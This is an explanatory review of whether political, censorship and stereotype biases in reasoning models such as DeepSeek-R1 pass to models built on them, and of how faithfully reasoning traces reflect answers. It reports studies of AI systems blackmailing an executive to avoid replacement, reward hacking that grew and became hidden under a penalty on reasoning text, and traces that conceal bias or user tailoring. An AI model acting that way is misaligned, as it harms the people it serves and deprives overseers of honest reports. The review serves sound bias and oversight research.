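# Whether the biases of reasoning models reach users of the models built on them

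## Ways of building on a reasoning model, and the argument that its biases carry over

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made these models widely known in 2024 and 2025, mostly through their results in mathematics and programming. Other developers then built assistants on such models. A developer can have another model answer from the reasoning model's written steps, train another model on text the reasoning model produced, or train the reasoning model itself further.

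If a reasoning model leans politically, avoids certain subjects or repeats social stereotypes, people who use assistants built on it could encounter the same faults without knowing where they came from. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) raise this worry about DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They warn that "its invisible guardrails can be inherited, and unwillingly propagated to downstream products", and that end users would be unaware of it. They give this as a reason for auditing R1, but they audit only DeepSeek's own models, so their study doesn't show whether the restrictions reach other developers' products. Whether a bias carries over depends on the type of bias and on how the second model uses the first.

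### How a model writes a trace and then an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, and a program draws one, appends it and repeats the step. The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek used to make R1, has 671 billion weights.

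Training adjusts a model's weights so that some continuations become more probable and others less. It starts with pre-training on a body of text, which was 14.8 trillion tokens for V3-Base. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, it generates responses, and a reward score determines which of them become more probable.

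A reasoning model produces everything it writes by the same procedure. A pair of tags encloses the first stretch of text, the reasoning trace, and whatever follows the closing tag is the final answer, the part meant for the user. Many services hide the trace or show only a summary. With $q$ for the question, $z$ for the trace, $a$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the weights, the probability of a whole output is

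$$p_\theta(z, a \mid q) = p_\theta(z \mid q)\; p_\theta(a \mid q, z)$$

The last factor shows that a bias can reach the answer in two ways. It can come through $z$, because the model computes the answer from text that includes the trace. It can also come directly from $\theta$, whatever the trace contains. The formula allows the answer to disagree with the trace.

DeepSeek's training method allowed the reasoning trace and the final answer to differ. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a first version, R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model produced 16 outputs for each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Automatic checks gave equal weight to a correct final answer and proper use of the tags, but did not reward the content of the reasoning itself. R1 also went through a stage with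 general questions, in which one reward model graded the helpfulness of the final answer alone and another graded the harmlessness of the trace and answer together. Training used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

### Political lean, censorship and stereotype

A bias is a systematic tilt in a model's answers that the question does not justify. Three types matter when asking whether biases carry over, and they behave differently enough that a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

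Political lean is a tilt for or against a party, an ideology or a government. A model has one if, whenever a user asks it to describe two rival parties' tax plans, it dwells on the aims of one and the faults of the other. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) collected 5,280 responses from six leading models and found rates of partisan bias above 91% in every one. Rates so close to 100% suggest that such tilts are common, but they help little in judging whether one model is more biased than another, a comparison that a claim of transmission needs.

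Censorship is selective refusal, omission or softening on politically sensitive subjects. For example, an assistant censors if it discusses Italy's handling of COVID-19 at length but gives an empty or evasive reply to the same question about China. Qiu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's restrictions might come from the training corpus, fine-tuning to fit a policy, or filtering of the model's output. Only the first two affect the model's weights.

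A model's answers can be biased by stereotypes, which are assumptions about a person based on the group they belong to. If a story mentions an old man and a young man without indicating which of them struggled with a phone, a model that regularly picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. DeepSeek tested R1 for this with the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), whose questions cover age, disability, gender identity, nationality, religion and several other attributes.

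### Four constructions

In the simplest arrangement, one model with one set of weights writes the reasoning trace and then the answer. R1 works this way. The sample outputs in *DeepSeek-R1* have the trace and answer in one continuous text from one model, although Qiu and colleagues describe a system in which R1's trace goes to a base model that writes the answer.

Most leading models of 2026 combine thinking and direct answering. DeepSeek-V4, which DeepSeek (2026) dates to April 24, 2026, has three settings: Non-think, Think High and Think Max. In the model card, DeepSeek recommends Non-think for routine daily tasks and low-risk decisions, which means many everyday answers involve no reasoning trace. DeepSeek's API long had separate names for a "chat" model and a "reasoner" model, but by the time of the experiments in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), both names led to V4-Flash,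 with thinking off for "chat" and on for "reasoner".

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that turning thinking off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models simply inserts an empty trace, after which the model answers directly. Training a model to keep the two modes apart takes some care. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, notes that the long thinking examples can dominate training, so that the model writes a trace even when the user has asked for none. To correct this, the developers paired every prompt with two responses, one with a trace and one without.

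In most current systems, "reasoning model" and "general-purpose model" are names for two modes of one set of weights, so a bias in those weights can affect both modes without any transfer. Some models still have only one mode. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) lists a version of Qwen3 that always reasons before answering and a version of DeepSeek-V3 that never does.

In a hand-off, one model writes the trace, and a second, with its own weights $\phi$, reads it and writes the answer, so the last factor of the formula becomes $p_\phi(a \mid q, z)$. DeepSeek used a hand-off while preparing training data for R1. R1-Zero's answers gave only the bare result, so DeepSeek gave V3 the question and R1-Zero's trace and had it write a readable solution. DeepSeek prompted V3 to stay consistent with the trace, add no new steps and not try to solve the problem itself. For the mathematical problems in this set, DeepSeek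 had already discarded traces that ended in a wrong result.

In distillation, one model (the teacher) writes text and another (the student) learns from it. The student keeps its own weights and adjusts them so that the teacher's text becomes more probable. In the basic form, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p_\phi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's response and $y_{<t}$ everything before it. The developer needs no access to the teacher's weights, and need not see its trace either. The method in *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) uses only the visible solutions of its teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. Hiding a trace therefore does not stop others from distilling the model that wrote it.

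A variant of distillation plays a large part in DeepSeek-V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, then used them as teachers for one general model. The general model writes the text, and training moves its token probabilities closer to those of the teachers. A general-purpose model can therefore have several reasoning models among its teachers.

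The fourth construction, a derived model, starts from the reasoning model's weights and changes them by further training. R1's licence allows anyone to do this. Before that training begins, the derived model is identical to the original, so it has every bias that the original's weights contain.

A model can belong to two of these classes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a student of R1 and also a derived model of Meta's Llama 3.3, since its training started from Llama's weights. A bias in its answers could come from either model.

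### DeepSeek's own models

DeepSeek's models show how hard it can be to tell which model a trait came from. To make R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand example traces and applied reinforcement learning. The resulting intermediate model then wrote solutions to a large set of problems. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, about 600,000, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that the next round of training started again from V3-Base rather than continuing from the intermediate model. R1 therefore inherited from the intermediate model only through text, as a student model does, before a last round of reinforcement learning.

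The same 800,000 examples trained six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Llama, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning only. The make-up of the data matters for any claim about bias:

| Type of example | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 49% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26% |
| Science and logic | 20,519 | 3% |
| General (writing, factual questions, role-play and the like) | 177,812 | 22% |

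DeepSeek describes the whole set as R1's output, but according to its more detailed account, much of the general part reuses V3's fine-tuning data, and V3 also wrote the trace for some tasks. If one of the six students gives slanted answers about politics, it may well have learned to do so from V3's examples rather than R1's.

DeepSeek had in turn used an internal R1 model to help generate V3's training examples for mathematics, competition programming and logic puzzles, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). R1's responses helped to train a specialist model for each area, and these specialists generated the final examples. For creative writing, role-play and simple factual questions, an older model, V2.5, generated the examples and human annotators checked them.

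In a trial on V2.5, training on the distilled data raised the MATH-500 score from 74.6 to 83.2 and roughly doubled the average response length, from 769 to 1,510. DeepSeek had listed excessive length among the faults of R1's text, so the student model acquired an unwanted trait along with the skill. However, length is a feature of every example in the data, while a political lean may not show in any of them.

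A bias that V3 and R1 share is poor evidence that either passed it to the other, because both were built on V3-Base and each learned from text produced by the other's line of models. The bias may have been in V3-Base from the start. V3-Base may itself have learned unintentionally from OpenAI's models, since DeepSeek found many of their answers among the web pages in its pre-training data.

### The argument in four premises

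The case for expecting users to meet a reasoning model's biases in other products rests on four premises.

1. The reasoning model is biased.
2. Its trace, or the text it supplies for training, carries the bias.
3. The model built on it takes the bias up.
4. Nothing removes the bias before the user reads the answer.

The bias reaches the user if all four hold. Even if one fails, the user may encounter the same bias, because the second model could have acquired it from another source.

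The first premise needs separate evidence for each type of bias, and for stereotypes in R1 the evidence is mixed. On BBQ, where a higher score is better, R1 scored 96.6, V3 96.7 and o1 97.3. But on DeepSeek's own questions about discrimination and prejudice, without any outside filter, 19.7% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 20.3% of V3's and 7.2% of o1's. Neither test suggests that R1 is more prejudiced than V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

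Other reasoning models do differ from the models they came from. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matched ordinary versions. It scored only the final answers, using a judge model (a language model that rates other models' output) to decide which were stereotyped. When instructions pushed for bias without naming a target group, the rate was 1.82% for the ordinary versions and 6.85% after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The rise was larger after reinforcement learning. With neutral instructions, the fine-tuned models did no worse than the ordinary ones (4.46% against 4.91%). How far the first premise holds for stereotypes therefore depends on both the prompt and the model.

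Which of the other three premises is weakest depends on how the reasoning model is built upon. For a single model that thinks and then answers, it is the second, because a slanted answer can follow an innocuous trace. The third is almost trivial here, since the same weights produce both the trace and the answer. In their audit of R1, Qiu and colleagues found sensitive material in the trace that was missing from the answer. In such a case, the user meets censorship that was not in the trace. The doubt about the second premise concerns both how much the answer depends on the trace and how faithful the trace is, meaning how far it states what actually produced the answer.

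The third premise is the most doubtful in a hand-off, because the second model has its own weights and training and may follow, correct or ignore a slanted trace. Which it does depends heavily on its instructions. V3 was instructed to add nothing to R1-Zero's mathematics, and a model with similar instructions on a political question could do little to restore what a trace left out. The second model can also add a bias that the trace lacked.

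Distillation gives a different reason to doubt the second premise. Developers mostly want a reasoning teacher for its mathematics and code, which is what R1 contributed to V3, and a correct proof is unlikely to contain a view on Taiwan or on women in science. The premise would still hold if a student could acquire a teacher's trait from text that never mentions it, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning. A bias can pass to the student more directly when the training set includes general conversation, which made up 22% of the 800,000 examples.

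A derived model doesn't need text to inherit the bias, so the second premise is unnecessary. The third is true at the moment of copying. The fourth remains uncertain, because the new developer's training may weaken or remove the bias, on purpose or as a side effect, or leave it untouched.

The first premise also needs checking for censorship, because some of what users see on DeepSeek's official service comes from outside the model. The service compares each user's message with a list of keywords. When it finds a match, it sends the exchange to V3 for review against written standards, one of which requires compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. The service can then retract the reply. This filter raised R1's refusal rate on DeepSeek's 1,120 safety questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. Those questions dealt with matters such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, so the figures measure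 the strength of the filter, not the amount of political censorship. A company that downloads R1 receives the weights without the filter, so a test of the official service can overstate the censorship that a derived model will inherit.

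## How far the reasoning trace determines the answer

Users rarely read a model's reasoning trace, so a bias in the trace matters to them only if it changes the answer. Summing the probability of a whole output over every possible trace $z$ gives the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_z P(z \mid q)\; P(a \mid q, z)$$

A bias passes through the reasoning trace if slanted traces lead to slanted answers, and bypasses it if answers are slanted even when the trace is even-handed.

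To see how much of a bias takes each route, take two questions, $q_A$ and $q_B$, that are alike except for the feature suspected of triggering the bias. The difference between their answers splits exactly into two parts:

$$P(a \mid q_B) - P(a \mid q_A) = \underbrace{\sum_z \big[P(z \mid q_B) - P(z \mid q_A)\big]\, P(a \mid q_A, z)}_{\text{through the trace}} + \underbrace{\sum_z P(z \mid q_B)\,\big[P(a \mid q_B, z) - P(a \mid q_A, z)\big]}_{\text{bypassing the trace}}$$

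Suppose a user asks a model to assess a tax plan, once under the name of Party A and once under the name of Party B. The plan is the same both times. To keep the sum short, suppose also that every trace is either mainly critical of the plan or not. The figures are invented:

| | Party A's name | Party B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Trace is mainly critical | 30% | 60% |
| Unfavourable answer after a critical trace | 80% | 90% |
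| Unfavourable answer after any other trace | 10% | 20% |
| Unfavourable answer overall | 31% | 62% |

The political lean amounts to 31 percentage points. Now move the traces that the model wrote for Party B over to Party A's question, changing only the name. Unfavourable answers would then make up 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52%. That is 21 points above Party A's 31%, so 21 points of the lean pass through the trace. The other 10 bypass it, because the model is harsher on Party B after the same kind of trace. (Moving Party A's traces to Party B's question gives the same split in this example, but it need not in general.)

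If a developer retrained this model so that 30% of its traces about each party's plan were critical, it would still give an unfavourable answer 41% of the time for Party B's plan and 31% of the time for Party A's, and someone who read only the traces would not see this difference.

A real model can write too many traces to list, so experimenters estimate these probabilities by generating many outputs, or they change the trace and see whether the answer changes. The experiments below use these methods on single models that write both the trace and the answer.

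### Inserting reasoning into a trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, changed the reasoning trace while keeping the question the same. They used 50 questions, each asking for a list of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century or the most famous beverage companies. Such questions have no single right answer, but models answer them very consistently. For example, Einstein appears in over 99% of the lists of scientists. Each question had one item that appeared this consistently, which the researchers called the expected element.

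They then began the model's trace with a sentence about leaving that item out, and let the model write the rest of the trace and the answer. One version gave the extreme reason that the model must avoid Einstein because he is human and it hates humans. The other gave the plausible reason that pseudo-scientific groups and political propaganda had co-opted Einstein's name. They tested R1 and two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 235 billion and 8 billion weights. Each model answered each question 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each version, for a total of 45,000 outputs. The table shows how often the expected item appeared in the answer.

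| Model | No insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The question never changed, so the inserted text must have caused the drop. The text affected R1 less than the Qwen models, and its effect on R1 varied widely from one question to another. In a small case study, a sentence inserted in the user's message led the model to write that the user wanted the item left out, while the same sentence in the trace led it to write "I should avoid" the item, as if the decision were its own.

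Hao and colleagues also asked the models why the item was missing. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, R1 mentioned it in 5.1% of cases, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. When it was plausible, the rates were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. Otherwise the models mostly gave unrelated explanations, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields.

These rates are probably somewhat too low. An explanation counted only if it restated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. There were also 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the number of outputs with an insertion, so some must have asked about an item that was in the list. R1 kept the item often enough for this to matter. But Qwen3-8B rarely kept it and almost never mentioned the extreme reason, so the pattern doesn't depend on this flaw. A user who suspects a slanted answer can't rely on finding the cause by asking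 the model.

To investigate why the models left out the inserted reason, the experimenters compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity during these explanations with patterns associated with particular traits. The closest match was with sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. The highest correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.41 for dishonesty. This is weak evidence because these are the highest values across the 50 items and come from the smallest model.

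### Text the model would have written itself

A political lean or a stereotype comes from the model's weights and may show only in which facts the trace brings up and how much it emphasizes them. An order to leave out Einstein is much blunter. A model could obey such an order in its trace and still be insensitive to slight differences in selection or emphasis.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives this objection some support. Its experiments used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. The experimenters took traces that led to blackmail and inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. These sentences had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences taken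 from other models' traces, or from the same model's traces in other runs, had little more effect.

Inserted text had a large effect on lists of scientists and little effect on blackmail, probably because Hao and colleagues' sentence specified the change to the answer and came before the model had planned anything. A sentence expressing doubt in the middle of a blackmail plan has to reverse the plan, and Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored such sentences or soon overrode them.

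They got much larger effects with text that the model itself could have written at that point. They kept the trace up to a chosen sentence, had the model write the next part many times (resampling), and selected continuations that expressed the meaning they wanted. For some of these meanings, blackmail fell by as much as 100%. A naturally arising bias also works through text the model writes itself, so handwritten insertions can understate how much such a bias affects the answer through the trace.

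Some parts of a trace have little effect on the answer. In the same scenario, models often wrote that their own survival took precedence over other ethical considerations. Models tend to restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole trace. Removing the remarks about survival barely changed the decisions, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means no change. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email to the executive, had a larger effect. A prejudiced remark in a trace might likewise have little to do with a prejudiced answer, and finding out requires a test that removes the remark.

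Their next experiment comes closer to a hidden bias. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from R1 answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. The experimenters selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that option at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model the start of the trace, adding one sentence at a time. From each point, the model completed its response 100 times.

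This is the same as moving Party B's traces to Party A's question. With the hint gone from the prompt, it could affect the answer only through the trace. The model still shifted towards the hinted option, and it shifted more when it received more of the old trace. Usually no single sentence accounted for the change. The hint had affected many small choices, including whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind in a trace, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". Because they picked questions on which the hint worked, the experiment shows how a hidden influence can travel through a trace, but not how often it does. Hints of this type usually leave the answer unchanged.

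To study social bias, the experimenters had Qwen3-8B read a résumé for a mid-level IT job and decide whether to interview the candidate. The résumé stayed the same except for the name, which suggested a Black or White woman or man. They chose eight prompts on which the decision varied from run to run and generated 500 traces for each combination of prompt and name. They then grouped similar sentences from the traces and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each type. Remarks that the candidate's earlier job was more senior, for instance, made the model much more likely to refuse an interview.

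Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in such traces. Yet the mix of sentences differed between the traces for Black women and White men, the two groups with the largest difference in decisions. The sentences that appeared more often for one group tended to push the decision in the direction of the overall bias, though the correlation was modest (0.25). In a statistical model, differences in which sentences appeared in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on average. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

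The 77.5% figure calls for some caution because it comes from a regression on the sentences that appeared, without resampling. A regression can't easily separate a sentence that changes a decision from one that only states it. Even so, the experiment addresses much of the objection. The bias came from the model's weights, with no instruction in the trace, and much of it seems to have affected the decision through the written reasoning.

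Whether a bias passes through a trace is a separate question from whether a reader can find it there. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out several conditions for a faithful trace, including that its steps make a difference to the answer and that it disclose every factor critical to the answer. The résumé traces appear to meet the first condition. They fail the second, because the candidates' apparent ethnicity and gender affected the decisions and the traces gave only other reasons.

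### Influences that the trace leaves out

Evidence that models omit such influences predates R1. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step about multiple-choice questions. In one test, they reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models then often picked that position and justified the choice at length without mentioning the order. Such biases cut accuracy by up to 36%. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the reasoning itself to see whether the answer changed, for example by cutting it short or adding mistakes. Models sometimes gave the right answer despite errors in the steps, which suggests that the answer did not depend on those steps.

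Neither study used models trained specifically to reason, and later models do somewhat better. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the prompt contained a ready-made answer, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned in about 25% of cases and R1 in about 39%. Barez and colleagues, who also describe the experiment, note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A trace may leave out a hint like this and still describe reasoning that contributed to the answer, as the transplanted traces did.

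Studies with planted hints also don't show whether the problem arises with ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tests this without hints, using 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", for which exactly one answer should be yes. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the example trace, it reasoned from the hemispheres. When asked the reverse, for which the correct answer is yes, it still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example trace for that question, it dismissed the comparison as meaningless for places on different continents.

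Arcuschin and colleagues generated ten responses to every question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions: accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that whole group of questions, and the less accurate version was the one whose correct answer went against the lean. The rates for some of the models were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
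|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.04% |

Reasoning models did well, and thinking mode cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count from 89 pairs to two. But the rate rose slightly when the experimenters raised the limit on Claude's trace from 1,024 tokens to 64,000. With the higher limit, the model invented reasons to answer yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

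The criteria count only strong and repeated contradictions, so 0.37% isn't an estimate of how often R1's traces leave something out. The lean towards yes or no is also far simpler than a political lean or a stereotype, but the way the traces hid it is relevant to those biases too. The model commonly changed a fact between the two questions, such as a film's release date, or switched to another argument, so that each trace supported its own answer. A reader would have to compare the two traces to notice. Less often, the model reasoned the same way for both questions but failed to reverse its answer, so the bias affected the answer without acting through the trace.

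Arcuschin and colleagues concede that a change of wording might lead the model to recall different facts, without any prior preference for an answer. But they also found that the model's internal state already held some information about which way it would lean before the reasoning began. A bias could be even less visible in the trace of a model that does more of its computation outside the written steps. OpenAI's Astra works partly this way, using a technique called recurrent depth, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

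### Answers that follow the user's politics

A model can also slant its answer towards the user's apparent politics. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces record this slant. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4, 5,000 prompts that each contained a clue to the user's preferences. A fifth of the prompts concerned politics, with a liberal and a conservative side; one scenario was a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The rest concerned topics such as ethics and the user's level of expertise.

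The clue was either a summary of the user's views or material such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how an assistant receives data it looks up. A judge model read the trace and the answer in separate steps, seeing only one at a time. It marked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the response and whether the answer agreed with the user's views.

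With $F$ for the share of answers that took the user's side, and $V$ for the share of those whose trace recorded the decision, the rate of unrecorded tailoring is

$$U = F\,(1 - V)$$

Across all models, $F$ was between 43% and 58%, depending on how the clue arrived. On every model, $U$ was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran at the lower of its two thinking settings and got raw material from a tool, it took the user's side in about 25% of its answers without recording a decision to do so in the trace ($U$).

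This doesn't prove that the clue caused a quarter of the answers. With only two sides to choose from, some answers would match the user's view by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced but didn't eliminate this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the clue. Their main rates also pool all five subjects, so the rate for politics alone could be higher or lower. A trace that mentioned the user's politics could also count as unrecorded if it contained no stated intention to act on them.

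They also tested whether reading the trace helps detect tailoring. GPT-5.6-Luna scored each conversation for how far the answer seemed adapted to the user, first without the trace and then with it. They measured how often it scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one, where 50% is chance. With the trace, it did so 71% to 73% of the time. The trace added one to two points when the clue was in the user's message, but made no detectable improvement when the clue came from a tool. The older GPT-4o-mini gained two to three points from the trace in every condition, but was less accurate overall. Most of what these models could detect was already visible without the trace.

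Instructing the assistants to name the source of everything that shaped their answers helped only some of them. The gap in unrecorded tailoring between clues in tool results and clues in user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring rose for clues in user messages. OpenAI's two open-weight models recorded the tailoring more often when they reasoned for longer, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed no clear change.

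All of this concerns bias that changes with the user. A test that checks whether the trace mentions a clue in the prompt would miss a fixed bias in the model's weights, because there is no such clue to mention.

### Penalising what a trace contains

A developer might try to remove a bias by training the model not to express it in its traces. An accident at Google shows how this can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model.

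Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the trace, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in the first run.

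The penalty had made the traces look better while the behaviour got worse. The 61% figure is based on a word count, so it doesn't show a fall in shortcuts. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Reward hacking isn't a social or political bias, and the same training might affect stereotypes differently. But DeepSeek did apply a reward of this general type to R1, since its harmlessness score covered both the trace and the answer. Such training could remove stereotyped remarks from the traces without making the answers less biased, as with the retrained model in the tax example.

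Even without such training, a trace can affect the answer and still omit what biased it, so a trace that shows no bias does not prove that the answer is unbiased. Read one at a time, the hiring traces contained ordinary remarks about seniority and experience. Macar and colleagues could see the bias only by comparing thousands of traces for the same résumés under different names.

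## Whether thinking before answering makes answers more or less biased

If much of a model's bias passes through its trace, as the résumé experiment suggests, the model might seem likely to be fairer without one. But it could be just as biased, or more so, when it answers at once. To find out, researchers put the same questions to one model in both modes. When the model thinks first, the gap between its answers to two questions that differ only in the suspected feature is $P(a \mid q_B) - P(a \mid q_A)$, as before. With $\varnothing$ for an empty trace, the gap when it answers directly is

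$$P(a \mid q_B, \varnothing) - P(a \mid q_A, \varnothing)$$

Thinking adds bias if it moves the gap further from zero. Researchers have found both increases and decreases in stereotyping, largely because they gave the models different tasks and counted different things. Few have compared models' political lean with and without thinking.

### Pairs of records that differ only in sex or race

Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, compared models' decisions about people with and without thinking. They tested three models with about 32 billion weights each: Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. The models had to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether a credit-card holder will default on the next payment. The records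 came from Adult, COMPAS and Credit, three public datasets that fairness researchers often use.

For each dataset, a program turned 5,000 records into short prose descriptions. It then wrote a second version of each description, changing only the person's sex (for income and credit) or race (for reoffending, White or Non-White) and any pronouns. The model answered Yes or No to both versions, once with an empty trace and once with thinking. It always chose the most probable next token, so a difference between the two answers could not come from random sampling.

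The table counts the 41,404 pairs for which the model gave a readable answer every time:

| | Answers agree with thinking | Answers differ with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers agree without thinking | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Answers differ without thinking | 620 | 68 |

The models gave different answers to the two versions in 688 pairs (1.7%) without thinking and 3,576 pairs (8.6%) with thinking. The rate rose for every model on every dataset. A smaller test used Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which wrote reasoning traces only because the prompt asked for them. Thinking led these models to give different answers in 614 pairs where their answers had matched, and matching answers in 82 pairs where they had differed.

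In the main test, thinking created almost six disagreements for every one it resolved, but this ratio depends heavily on the small number of disagreements there were to resolve. Thinking removed 620 of the 688 disagreements that direct answering had produced (90%) and introduced disagreements in 3,508 of the 40,716 pairs that had agreed (8.6%).

Direct answering produced so few disagreements partly because the models often gave everyone the same answer. In 4,981 of 5,000 pairs, QwQ without thinking predicted that neither version of the defendant would reoffend. A model that answers No to nearly everyone will rarely treat two people differently, but its predictions are of little use.

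With thinking, QwQ changed about 52% of those No answers to Yes. If it had changed them independently for the two versions of each defendant, the share of pairs with one Yes and one No would have been about

$$2 \times 0.52 \times 0.48 \approx 0.50$$

The observed share was 7%, so thinking usually moved both versions the same way. Pan and colleagues did this calculation for all nine combinations of model and dataset. They concluded that, because the direct answers were so uniform, almost any process that changed many answers would create more disagreements than it resolved.

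### Following the gap through the trace

To see when the disagreements arose, Pan and colleagues divided each trace into ten parts of equal length. They gave the model the question and the first part, closed the trace there and read off the probability that it would answer Yes rather than No. They repeated this with the first two parts, the first three and so on up to the full trace. With $S_{1:k}$ for the first $k$ parts, the gap at each cut is

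$$\text{gap}_k = P(\text{Yes} \mid q_A, S^A_{1:k}) - P(\text{Yes} \mid q_B, S^B_{1:k})$$

Each version of the record keeps its own trace, so the method measures the whole gap at that point. It doesn't separate the part of the gap that passes through the trace from the part that bypasses it, which transplanting a trace can do.

In the pairs where thinking created a disagreement, the average size of the gap grew from 0.024 without a trace to 0.835 with the full trace. Typically, one version kept its initial answer while the other drifted to the opposite one. In the pairs where thinking resolved a disagreement, the gap shrank from 0.143 to 0.022. Pan and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen3-32B alone with the traces cut into five or twenty parts, and the results were similar.

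Some of this pattern follows from how Pan and colleagues sorted the pairs, since the gap must grow in any pair that starts in agreement and ends in disagreement. The size of the final gap is more informative, because the model ended nearly certain of opposite answers when it could have ended close to undecided on both versions, with one just on the Yes side. Pan and colleagues therefore describe thinking as an amplifier of confidence that strengthens whichever answer the reasoning is drifting towards, whether or not the drift has anything to do with sex or race.

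When the model thought before answering, the answers that depended on sex or race looked as certain as the others, so a user or an auditor can't rely on the model's confidence to find them. Without thinking, such answers tended to be close calls, which a developer could send to a person for review.

### Why group averages hid the change

Fairness audits often compare groups, for example by subtracting the share of women who receive a Yes from the share of men who do. By that measure, thinking increased the gap in four of the nine combinations, reduced it in four and left it unchanged in one:

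| Model | Prediction | Pairs that differ, direct | Pairs that differ, thinking | Group gap, direct | Group gap, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Income | 2.1% | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
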